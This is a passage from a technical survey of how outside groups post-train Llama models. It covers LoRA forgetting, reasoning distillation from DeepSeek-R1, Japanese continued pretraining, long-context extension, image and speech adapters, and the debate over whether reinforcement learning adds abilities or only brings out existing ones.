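Biderman and colleagues measured how much models forgot during training with three tests of common sense and school science. When trained on programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning, forgot less, and produced a wider variety of solutions. In mathematics, its advantage in forgetting almost disappeared. After 16 passes through the data, its average score on the three tests was 56.7%, compared with 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

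Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights that the two methods produce, partly using models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of each. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the originals. The researchers call these new directions intruder dimensions. In Llama 2 7B they appeared at ranks as high as 256, but they were absent from a mathematics model trained at rank 2,048.

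The researchers then tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by only 0.1%, while forgetting fell by a third. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the effect is specific to intruder dimensions.

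Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed that LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning after a single task, though not at high learning rates. But when they trained a model on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, intruder dimensions accumulated and the model lost earlier skills faster than it did with full fine-tuning. This could matter to a group that used a new adapter for each of Tülu 3's three stages. However, the experiment used RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on classification tasks, so Llama might behave differently.

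These findings are consistent with the Thinking Machines results, which concern how well a model learns its training task. But the claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning holds only for what an experiment measured. Some researchers doubt that adapters should imitate full fine-tuning at all. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* argues that LoRA works well because it keeps changes to the model small and simple, and that performance on new examples worsens when training goes beyond this limit.

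### Replications and improved versions

Several outside groups have repeated parts of the Thinking Machines work, mostly on small models from other families. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports training SmolLM3-3B with GRPO for 500 steps. Training with a rank-1 adapter produced the same reward curve as full fine-tuning and used much less memory, but the guide gives no test scores. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets with Qwen3-4B, again at about ten times the learning rate.

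Baseten tested the capacity claim by training Qwen3-4B on up to 30,000 examples to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while those of rank 8 and above kept up with it. Each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss by about 0.009, so there was no sharp point at which an adapter ran out of capacity. Clinical notes follow a template, and Baseten expects more varied material, such as mathematical proofs, to need higher ranks.

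Researchers have also proposed dozens of variants of LoRA meant to improve on it, and some report very large gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on such methods and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. They compared nine of the methods with ordinary LoRA on four models, including Llama 2 7B and 13B, and tuned each method separately. The best scores were all within one or two percentage points of each other. Some methods needed a learning rate ten times lower than ordinary LoRA, so a comparison at one shared rate could make either look better.

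### Adapters with a handful of numbers

If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, even a rank-1 adapter may be larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) with a method called TinyLoRA. It uses fixed random patterns to change how the strongest directions in each weight matrix combine. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and many matrices can share the same few strengths.

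Training a 13-parameter adapter (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training a 120-parameter adapter raised it to 95%. SFT with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%, as expected from the information argument.

The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned. Morris and colleagues also reproduce another team's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any of this training, 12 points higher than in their own evaluation. Training may therefore have raised the score a good deal just by getting the model to put its answers in the expected form. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

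Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

Kulkarni and colleagues found an even larger difference in October 2026 with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. TinyLoRA with up to four numbers changed the model's scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, by at most 1.9 points. An ordinary rank-32 adapter raised them by 18.9 and 5.5 points. The training problems were hard for this model, which solved about 3% of them at the start. In 90% of the groups, all four responses earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. But the rank-32 adapter learned from the same problems, so scarce rewards can't fully explain TinyLoRA's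 results. The researchers suspect that the few random patterns in TinyLoRA don't include a useful change for Llama.

Kulkarni and colleagues also showed that such a small adapter can be trained without gradients. Their program tries values for the adapter's few numbers, counts how many problems the model solves with each set, and uses a statistical model to choose what to try next. This takes no more memory than running the model, so a 24 GB card that is too small for GRPO could handle 27 Llama responses at once. On Qwen2.5-7B the method often beat GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B it did about as well as GRPO, which had gained almost nothing with so few trainable numbers.

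## Adding long reasoning, languages, longer documents, images and speech

The Tülu 3 team mostly improved things that Llama 3.1 could already do to some extent. Other groups have trained Llama models to reason for thousands of tokens before answering, write good Japanese, work with whole books, and take in images or speech. These groups used much the same methods, though often with far more data. For images and speech, they also attached new parts to the model. The main risk is that the model gets worse at what it could do before.

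### Reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model writes out long working before its answer, trying approaches, checking steps and correcting mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek produced such working by training a 671-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and the response had the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew to thousands of tokens. The responses of this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning to make R1.

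The working is ordinary text, so a smaller model can learn to produce it through SFT. DeepSeek tried this too. An intermediate version of R1 answered each problem several times, and the team kept only the responses with correct answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. They also removed responses that mixed languages or had very long paragraphs. After they added writing, translation and other general tasks, the training set had 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter programming. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion.

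DeepSeek trained four Qwen models and two Llama models on this set for two or three epochs, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The 8B Llama version started from the Llama 3.1 base model and the 70B version from Llama 3.3 Instruct. The table gives some of the results, including scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
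|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

This comparison leaves out the original Llama models, but the gains were clearly large. Tülu 3.1 8B scored 47.8 on the full MATH test after SFT, DPO and GRPO, while the distilled 8B model scored 89.1 on MATH-500. In Meta's tests, Llama 3.3 scored 50.5 on graduate-level science questions, about 15 points below the distilled version.

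Distillation also beat reinforcement learning on the same model. DeepSeek trained Qwen 2.5 32B with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science, and it scored 25 points lower on AIME than the distilled 32B model. One reason may be that distillation provides more information, as counted in the previous section. At about one bit per token, the distillation set could convey roughly four billion bits. If each reinforcement learning step used 512 responses, as R1-Zero's did, 10,000 steps could convey at most five million bits. A small model also rarely finds long correct solutions by itself. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7B model failed because its longer responses became repetitive, although a later run on a mathematics-focused 7B model worked.

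The distilled models' accuracy comes with long responses. On problems from 2024 competitions, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens for reasoning, while GPT-4o's entire answers averaged 711. A small model trained to imitate R1 can therefore be slow and expensive to run for its size. DeepSeek's comparison covers only mathematics, science and programming, so it does not show whether the training harmed other skills. Researchers still disagree about how much of the reasoning ability was already present in the base models.

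### Hermes 4 and hybrid reasoning

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrid models from Nous Research, an American company known for post-training Llama models. The models can either reason at length or answer quickly. The 70B and 405B versions start from Llama 3.1, and a 14B version starts from Qwen3.

Their dataset had about five million examples and 19 billion tokens, more than four times as many tokens as DeepSeek's. For general tasks, a model rewrote a passage of web text as another kind of document, for example turning a Wikipedia article into a rap song. It then wrote a task inspired by the result and answered it. A different model graded the answer, since models tend to rate their own writing more highly. For many reasoning tasks, the team used about a thousand automatic verifiers like those in RLVR, but only to choose which responses to include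 in the SFT data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the reasoning.

Training used 192 Nvidia B200 processors and covered 56 billion tokens, or about three passes through the data. The 70B model took 12,864 B200-hours, less than three days on that cluster, and the 405B model took 71,616, about fifteen and a half days. The same work would take more H100-hours, because a B200 is considerably faster than an H100.

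| Test | 70B direct | 70B reasoning | 405B direct | 405B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 | 81.9 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 66.1 | 39.4 | 70.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.5 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 61.4 |
| MMLU | 76.7 | 88.4 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| IFEval | 82.2 | 78.7 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

Reasoning greatly improved Hermes 4's scores on hard problems and slightly lowered its scores for following precise instructions. Its direct mode, without reasoning, was rather weak. Meta's instruct version of the 405B model scored 49.0 on graduate-level science questions, almost ten points more than Hermes 4 in direct mode, though the two teams ran the test differently. In tests by Teknium and colleagues, Cogito 405B, another hybrid model, scored 90.4 on MMLU in direct mode, while Hermes 4 scored 73.6. Reasoning examples dominated the training, which may explain the gap between the modes. They were more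 than twice as numerous as the other examples and had five times as many tokens on average.

The extra data also gave only a small improvement over DeepSeek's simpler recipe. In reasoning mode, Hermes 4 70B beat R1-Distill-Llama 70B by 3.5 points on AIME 2024 and about one point on GPQA. DeepSeek had the advantage of starting from Llama 3.3.

Reasoning models can also fail to finish their reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen-based 14B model reached its length limit while still reasoning in 60% of responses. The team let it reason for 30,000 tokens, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and trained it only on the tokens that mark where to stop. Unfinished responses fell to 0.1%, and the score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. The Llama-based versions did not need this extra training.

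Newer models have made these Llama versions hard to recommend. Qwen3 14B, as post-trained by its own developers, scored 77.5 on AIME 2024 in the Hermes 4 tests, higher than the 70B Llama version. Developers who want a reasoning model can now start from one that already reasons well. Distillation remains common, but copying a good reasoning model brings no gain once the student is close to its level, as the Allen Institute found with Olmo 3.

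### Japanese and the Swallow models

SFT examples can teach a model to answer in Japanese, but they contain too little text to teach it much about Japan or to make its writing fluent. Groups that add a language therefore usually start with continued pretraining, which trains the model on ordinary text in the new language using the same next-token loss that Meta used in pretraining.

In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe the first Swallow models, which they made at the Tokyo Institute of Technology from Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. They trained each on about 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English. By the rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, the 70B run needed about 4.2 × 10²² operations, or very roughly 29,000 H100-hours at a typical speed.

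The team first changed the vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, mostly suited to English, and breaks many Japanese characters into separate bytes. The word 猫 (cat) takes three tokens, none of which means anything alone. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese characters, words and parts of words. Each new token needs a vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The team initially set this to the average of the vectors for the old tokens that the new one replaced. A new token for 猫 would start from the average of three byte vectors, and training would then adjust it.

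The larger vocabulary made generating Japanese up to 78% more efficient, so text that took 100 tokens with Llama 2 could take as few as about 56. It had no consistent effect on answer quality, except that scores for summarising articles were 5–15% lower than those of a version trained with the old vocabulary.

| Model | Japanese average | Japanese factual questions | English average | English factual questions |
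|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.0 | 34.1 | 49.0 | 62.7 |
| Swallow 7B | 39.4 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 52.6 | 62.7 | 82.4 |
| Swallow 70B | 55.3 | 69.6 | 60.4 | 77.6 |

The models gained most on factual questions in Japanese and lost most on factual questions in English. Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. The 70B model's accuracy on word problems rose from 35.6 to 48.4 in Japanese and fell from 52.8 to 48.7 in English. Translation into Japanese improved at every model size, but translation into English got worse. In a separate experiment, mixing about 22 million pairs of matching Japanese and English sentences into the training text improved translation in both directions, without consistently helping or harming other tasks.

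The largest gains came in the first 20 billion tokens, though scores were still rising at 100 billion. Swallow 13B averaged 46.3 on the Japanese tests, while two models of the same size that Japanese developers had trained from scratch averaged 28.9 and 29.2. But Llama 2 13B had already averaged 39.6, so more than half of Swallow's lead came from Meta's pretraining.

Later versions used more, and more varied, training data. The download page for one of them, Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.1* (2024), lists about 200 billion tokens, including mathematics and program code, and describes the model's English abilities as retained. According to Swallow LLM's website, the 8B model gained 6.3 points on Japanese tasks. Programming ability was harder to preserve. Swallow LLM reports that Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B, from March 2025, scored 14.0 points lower on a Japanese version of HumanEval than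 the model it started from. The drop had been more than 20 points before the team used a language model to clean up the code in the training data.

These versions have replaced the original Swallow. In June 2025, the team released another Llama 3.1 version, which it describes as better at mathematics and code (Swallow LLM, *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5*, 2025). The team has also applied the method to Google's Gemma 2. Swallow LLM reports that the 2B version gained 7.3 points in Japanese and again lost a little in English, so the trade-off is not limited to Llama.

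### Forgetting and its remedies

The drop in Swallow's English ability is an example of forgetting. Training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss on the new text. If changing a weight makes Japanese easier to predict, training changes it, even if the same weight helped the model recall English facts.

The most common remedy is replay, mixing some of the old kind of data into the new. Swallow's 10% of English text served this purpose. Outside groups don't have Llama's pretraining data, so they use public text that they hope is similar. Replay also uses computing that could have gone to the new data, since each English token in Swallow's mix takes the place of a Japanese one.

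A lower learning rate keeps the weights closer to where they started but slows learning. Swallow 70B lost 2.3 points in English, while the smaller versions lost about five. Its learning rate was half of theirs, which may have helped, but larger models may also forget less, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA also tends to limit forgetting.

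It is also possible to repair some of the damage afterwards by merging models. In the simplest form, a program takes two models with the same architecture and averages each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = (original weight + trained weight) / 2

A model with a single weight, w, shows why this can work. Suppose its English loss is (w − 1)² and its Japanese loss is (w − 2)². The original model has w = 1, and Japanese training moves w to 2.

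| Model | w | English loss | Japanese loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| After Japanese training | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average keeps three quarters of the Japanese gain and undoes three quarters of the English damage, because the loss rises slowly near its lowest point and faster further away. Merging needs only arithmetic on the two files, not training. However, the losses of real models are not such simple curves. Averaging generally works only if the models started from the same weights and have not moved too far apart, so developers have to test the result.

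The Swallow team used a related technique to make a chat model. Swallow LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024) lists SFT and "Chat Vector" as the methods behind its instruct versions. A chat vector is the difference between Meta's instruct weights and its base weights, and developers add it to a model that has had further pretraining:

new weight = Swallow base + (Llama 3 Instruct − Llama 3 base)

If a weight is 0.50 in Llama 3's base model, 0.53 in its instruct model and 0.46 in Swallow, the new weight is 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.49. A group can therefore get some of the effect of Meta's post-training without Meta's examples. Because the team also used SFT, the scores of the finished models do not show how much the vector contributed.

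### Longer documents and ProLong

The first Llama 3 models could handle only 8,192 tokens at once, about 6,000 English words. Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton extended the 8B model to 524,288 tokens, enough for several novels, and called the result ProLong (*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, 2024).

The limit comes partly from how Llama represents the order of words. In each attention calculation, the model splits a token's 128 numbers into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates each point by an angle that depends on the token's position:

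angle of pair i at position m = m × base^(−i/64), for i = 0 to 63

Attention compares these rotated points, so its result depends on how far apart two tokens are. This scheme is called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, the last pair turns by only 1.2 degrees over 8,192 tokens. Over 65,536 tokens it would turn by 9.2 degrees, an angle that did not occur in Meta's training.

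Raising the base slows the rotation. A common rule multiplies it by t^(d/(d−2)), where t is the increase in length and d is the number of values being rotated:

8^(128/126) = 8.27, so the new base is 8.27 × 500,000 ≈ 4.1 million

This brings the slowest pair back to 1.2 degrees at the new maximum length. Gao and colleagues trained on five billion tokens with each of three bases and found that an even higher one worked better:

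| RoPE base | Looking up a value in a long file | Long-document average | Short-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million (original) | 25.8 | 29.1 | 65.0 |
| 4 million | 81.3 | 48.7 | 65.3 |
| 8 million | 96.0 | 54.6 | 65.5 |

The final model was trained in two stages. The first used 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 65,536, with a base of 8 million, and took 2,200 H100-hours. The second used another 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 524,288, with a base of 128 million, and took 12,200 H100-hours. The second stage needed more compute mainly because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones in its document. R1-Distill-Llama 8B made two or three passes through DeepSeek's examples, which would take about 950 to 1,400 H100-hours at the speed of the first stage.

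For long texts, the team used books and program code, joining all the files of a software project into a single document. They expected short texts to help preserve the model's other skills, and found that they also helped with long documents. Training only on long texts made the model better at predicting the next word of a book but worse at answering questions about long documents. A mix of 60% long and 40% short texts worked best.

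The short texts were a form of replay, and their quality affected the model's math scores. The Llama 3 8B base model scored 44.7 on GSM8K. After training, it scored 39.4 when the short texts were all educational web pages and 46.6 when they were a mix that included Wikipedia, mathematical web pages and the Tülu 2 data. The researchers also kept the peak learning rate at 10⁻⁵, a tenth of Swallow 7B's.

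A final round of SFT used only short conversations. Adding synthetic questions about long documents made the results worse in most of the mixes tested, perhaps because the model had already trained on enough long text.

On HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, ProLong averaged 49.4 at a length of 131,072 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 20 times as many tokens for long contexts, averaged 46.5, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 49.7. But on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that Gao and colleagues consider less reliable, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.3 and ProLong 71.9. ProLong can also accept novels of more than 180,000 tokens, but it did poorly on a test of understanding them. It correctly judged 20.3% of pairs of contradictory claims about the novels, while random guessing would get 25%.

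ProLong scored 58.9 on GSM8K, almost ten points below the 68.5 of the Llama 3 instruct model it started from. Most of this drop came from the final SFT rather than the long-document training. When the researchers gave the original instruct model the same SFT without any long-document training, its score fell to 60.7. The public conversations they used for SFT were evidently worse for mathematics than Meta's private data. Averaged over five short tasks, ProLong was only 0.4 points below the original.

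Meta had already raised the limit to 131,072 tokens with Llama 3.1, and outside groups soon extended that model further. *From 128K to 4M* (2025), for example, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and aimed for four million tokens. Meta then advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout, so few developers now need to extend a model themselves, but the findings about mixing short and long texts remain useful to those who do.

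### Images and the LLaVA design

Llama first looks up a vector for each token, and its layers then process those vectors. Any component that produces vectors of the right length can therefore supply input. In April 2023, Haotian Liu and colleagues released LLaVA, which added images this way to Vicuna, the chat model made from the first Llama.

The component that processed the images was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. It divides an image into 256 square patches and describes each one with a vector of 1,024 numbers. Vicuna 13B needs vectors of 5,120 numbers, so the researchers added a matrix, W, to convert them:

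input vector for Vicuna = W × patch vector from CLIP

W has 5,120 × 1,024 entries, or about 5.2 million. The 256 converted vectors go into the sequence next to the tokens of the user's question, and the model writes its answer as usual.

Training had two stages. First the team froze CLIP and Vicuna and trained only W on 595,000 captioned images, so that the converted vectors became meaningful input for Vicuna. Then they trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, both given as text, without access to the images. The two stages took about 4 and 10 hours on eight A100 processors, or about 112 A100-hours in total.

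After this training, Vicuna could describe an image and answer questions about it, though how well is less certain. GPT-4, used as the judge, gave LLaVA's answers 85.1% of the score it gave its own answers, which it had written from text descriptions of the images. That percentage has the same weaknesses as the 90% for Vicuna. The training examples lacked any detail that the captions left out.

The second stage changed Vicuna's own weights, which risks making the model forget earlier skills. Meta avoided this risk when it added images to Llama 3.2. The 11B and 90B versions are Llama 3.1 text models with extra layers for image information, and Meta trained those layers without changing the text weights. The model therefore handles text-only input exactly as before, but the extra layers add about three billion weights in the 11B version and 20 billion in the 90B.

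LLaVA's developers improved their design within six months by replacing W with a small two-layer network and training on about 1.2 million public examples. Meta's newer models no longer need such attachments. Llama 4's pretraining data included images, so even its base version could answer questions about charts. The LLaVA approach is still a way to connect a text-only model to a new kind of input with little compute.

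### Speech and LLaMA-Omni

The simplest way to talk to Llama is to have one program turn the user's speech into text, Llama write a reply, and another program read it aloud. This needs no training of Llama, but each step adds delay. In *LLaMA-Omni*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead fed speech directly into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and produced spoken replies while the model was still writing. They built their software on LLaVA's code, according to the model's page on Replicate, and their model takes in speech much as LLaVA takes in images.

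The encoder comes from Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model, and turns a recording into a long series of vectors. A small network called the speech adaptor joins every few consecutive vectors into one, because a spoken sentence produces many more vectors than a written sentence has tokens. Two further layers then convert the joined vectors into ones that Llama accepts as input. Llama writes its reply without first transcribing the question.

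For the output, the team added a speech decoder made of the same kind of layers as Llama. It takes the vectors that Llama computes for each token of the reply and predicts a series of numbered sound units, which another program turns into audio. A word can take a longer or shorter time to say, so the decoder may repeat a unit or output a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeats and deletes the blanks:

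1, 1, 2, blank, blank, 2, 3 → 1, 2, 2, 3

The blanks between the two 2s keep them from merging. The decoder doesn't have to wait for the whole text, so the spoken reply can begin after as little as 236 milliseconds.

The researchers created 200,000 spoken instructions with spoken replies by rewriting existing text examples in a more conversational style and converting them to audio with speech synthesis. They first trained the adaptor and Llama to give text replies to speech, then froze both and trained the decoder. Whisper's encoder stayed frozen throughout. Training took less than three days on four GPUs, or under 288 GPU-hours. So little training was enough because Whisper could already process speech and Llama could already answer questions.

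Fang and colleagues changed Llama's weights in the first stage, so their model could lose some of its skill with text. *Freeze-Omni* kept its language model frozen to prevent this. Other teams further reduced the compute needed by using smaller models. *SLAM-Omni* (2024) reports training a speech system built on Qwen2-0.5B in a single stage, which took about 15 hours on four A100s.

LLaMA-Omni's successor, LLaMA-Omni2, is built on Qwen 2.5 instead of Llama. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) tested five of these Qwen-based models, ranging from 0.5B to 14B parameters.

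## Whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

LLaMA-Omni's training clearly gave Llama 3.1 a new ability, since no prompt could have made the original model understand a recording. Reasoning is harder to judge. A Llama model that solves more mathematics problems after training may have learned new methods, or it may only have become more likely to use methods it had already learned from Meta's pretraining text. The answer affects how a group should spend its effort. The choice of base model matters most if post-training mostly brings out existing abilities, but good data and longer training are worth paying for if it can add new ones.

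### The two views

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the view that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The model in the paper was the original 65B Llama, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. That is too few to teach chemistry or French, yet the fine-tuned model can answer questions about both.

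How reinforcement learning works also supports the view that training brings out existing abilities. The algorithms can only reinforce responses that the model itself writes, so each solution that earns a reward is one that the model could already produce at that point in training.

Supporters of the second view accept this but point out that the model changes during training. Suppose a problem needs two steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 tries, too rarely to learn from. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model will solve the harder problem about a quarter of the time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing only against itself. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argued that reinforcement learning also expands what language models can solve if it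 goes on long enough. According to Ma and Anand's review of the debate in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), other researchers found that reinforcement learning can combine a model's existing skills into new ones.

SFT can add abilities more directly, because its examples can contain things the model would never have written.

### Testing the views with pass@k

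If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should find the same solutions when it gets enough tries. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

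| Tries per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 86.2% | 50.0% |

On one try, the trained model looks more than four times as good. With 128 tries, the base model solves far more, because training taught the model to solve one problem reliably but left it unable to solve the other. If training had instead raised the success rate on the second problem from 1% to 5%, the trained model would have led at any number of tries.

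*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the pattern in the table across mathematics, programming and questions about images. It compares Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, a model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its pass@256 fell.

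A Qwen model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, which the reinforcement learning they examined had not done.

A high pass@k can come from luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 12% right in 128 tries and 64% in 1,024. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, with at least one sound solution for 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, since a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests.

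Failure is harder to interpret, because a score of zero doesn't prove that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average will fail all of 256 tries 77% of the time. Pass@k also rewards variety, which reinforcement learning tends to reduce. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choice of tokens more random, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. At high k, pass@k is a poor measure of usefulness. Someone who asks one question and can't check the answer benefits greatly when the model's chance of answering correctly rises from 1% to 90%, whether or not the ability is new.

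### Llama and Qwen on a number game

Comparing Llama and Qwen models is a good way to test the two views because the same post-training often affects them differently. After SFT on the same Tülu 3 data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. Most of that gap must come from pretraining, but it isn't permanent. After SFT on examples from DeepSeek-R1, the 8B Llama came within four points of a 7B Qwen on MATH-500.

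In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the game Countdown to look for the cause of such differences. The game requires little mathematical knowledge. The player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

The team trained the base versions of Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B with PPO for 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished with a score of about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

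The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before any training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama 3.2 3B and even Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Llama showed these habits more often than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

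To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using particular habits. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples contained blank reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama reached only 30–35%, so longer responses alone did not help.

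Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers, so Llama can't have been copying solutions. It had learned a way of searching, which reinforcement learning could reward whenever the search succeeded. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Each view is right about one stage of this experiment, because SFT added the habits and reinforcement learning then brought them out.

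The examples came from the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general source. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, this Llama also performed about as well as Qwen. An equal amount of mathematical text without the habits helped little.

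Good habits may not be enough when a task requires knowledge the model lacks. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with chess puzzles. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3, then trained them with GRPO. The models wrote much fuller analyses, but their accuracy still levelled off, and Llama did worse than it had without the examples. The researchers suspect that neither model had learned enough about chess in pretraining.

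### OctoThinker's extra pretraining

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on competition mathematics with GRPO. The model tended to state a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores hardly improved, and on GSM8K they fell. Under the same training, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote gradually longer solutions and improved on every test the team tracked.

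The team tried to fix this with continued pretraining, which they call mid-training. In trial runs of 20 billion tokens, a carefully filtered collection of mathematical web pages led to much better results after reinforcement learning, while FineMath-4plus led to only slight gains and the same repetition. Adding long worked reasoning helped further but made the reinforcement learning unstable. The researchers steadied it by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

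The final models are versions of Llama trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion more that included worked solutions. The last stage was done in several ways, and the table gives scores for the version with both short and long solutions, before any reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | Original Llama | After 200 billion tokens | After 220 billion tokens |
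|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 55.1 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 20.8 | 34.4 | 42.6 |

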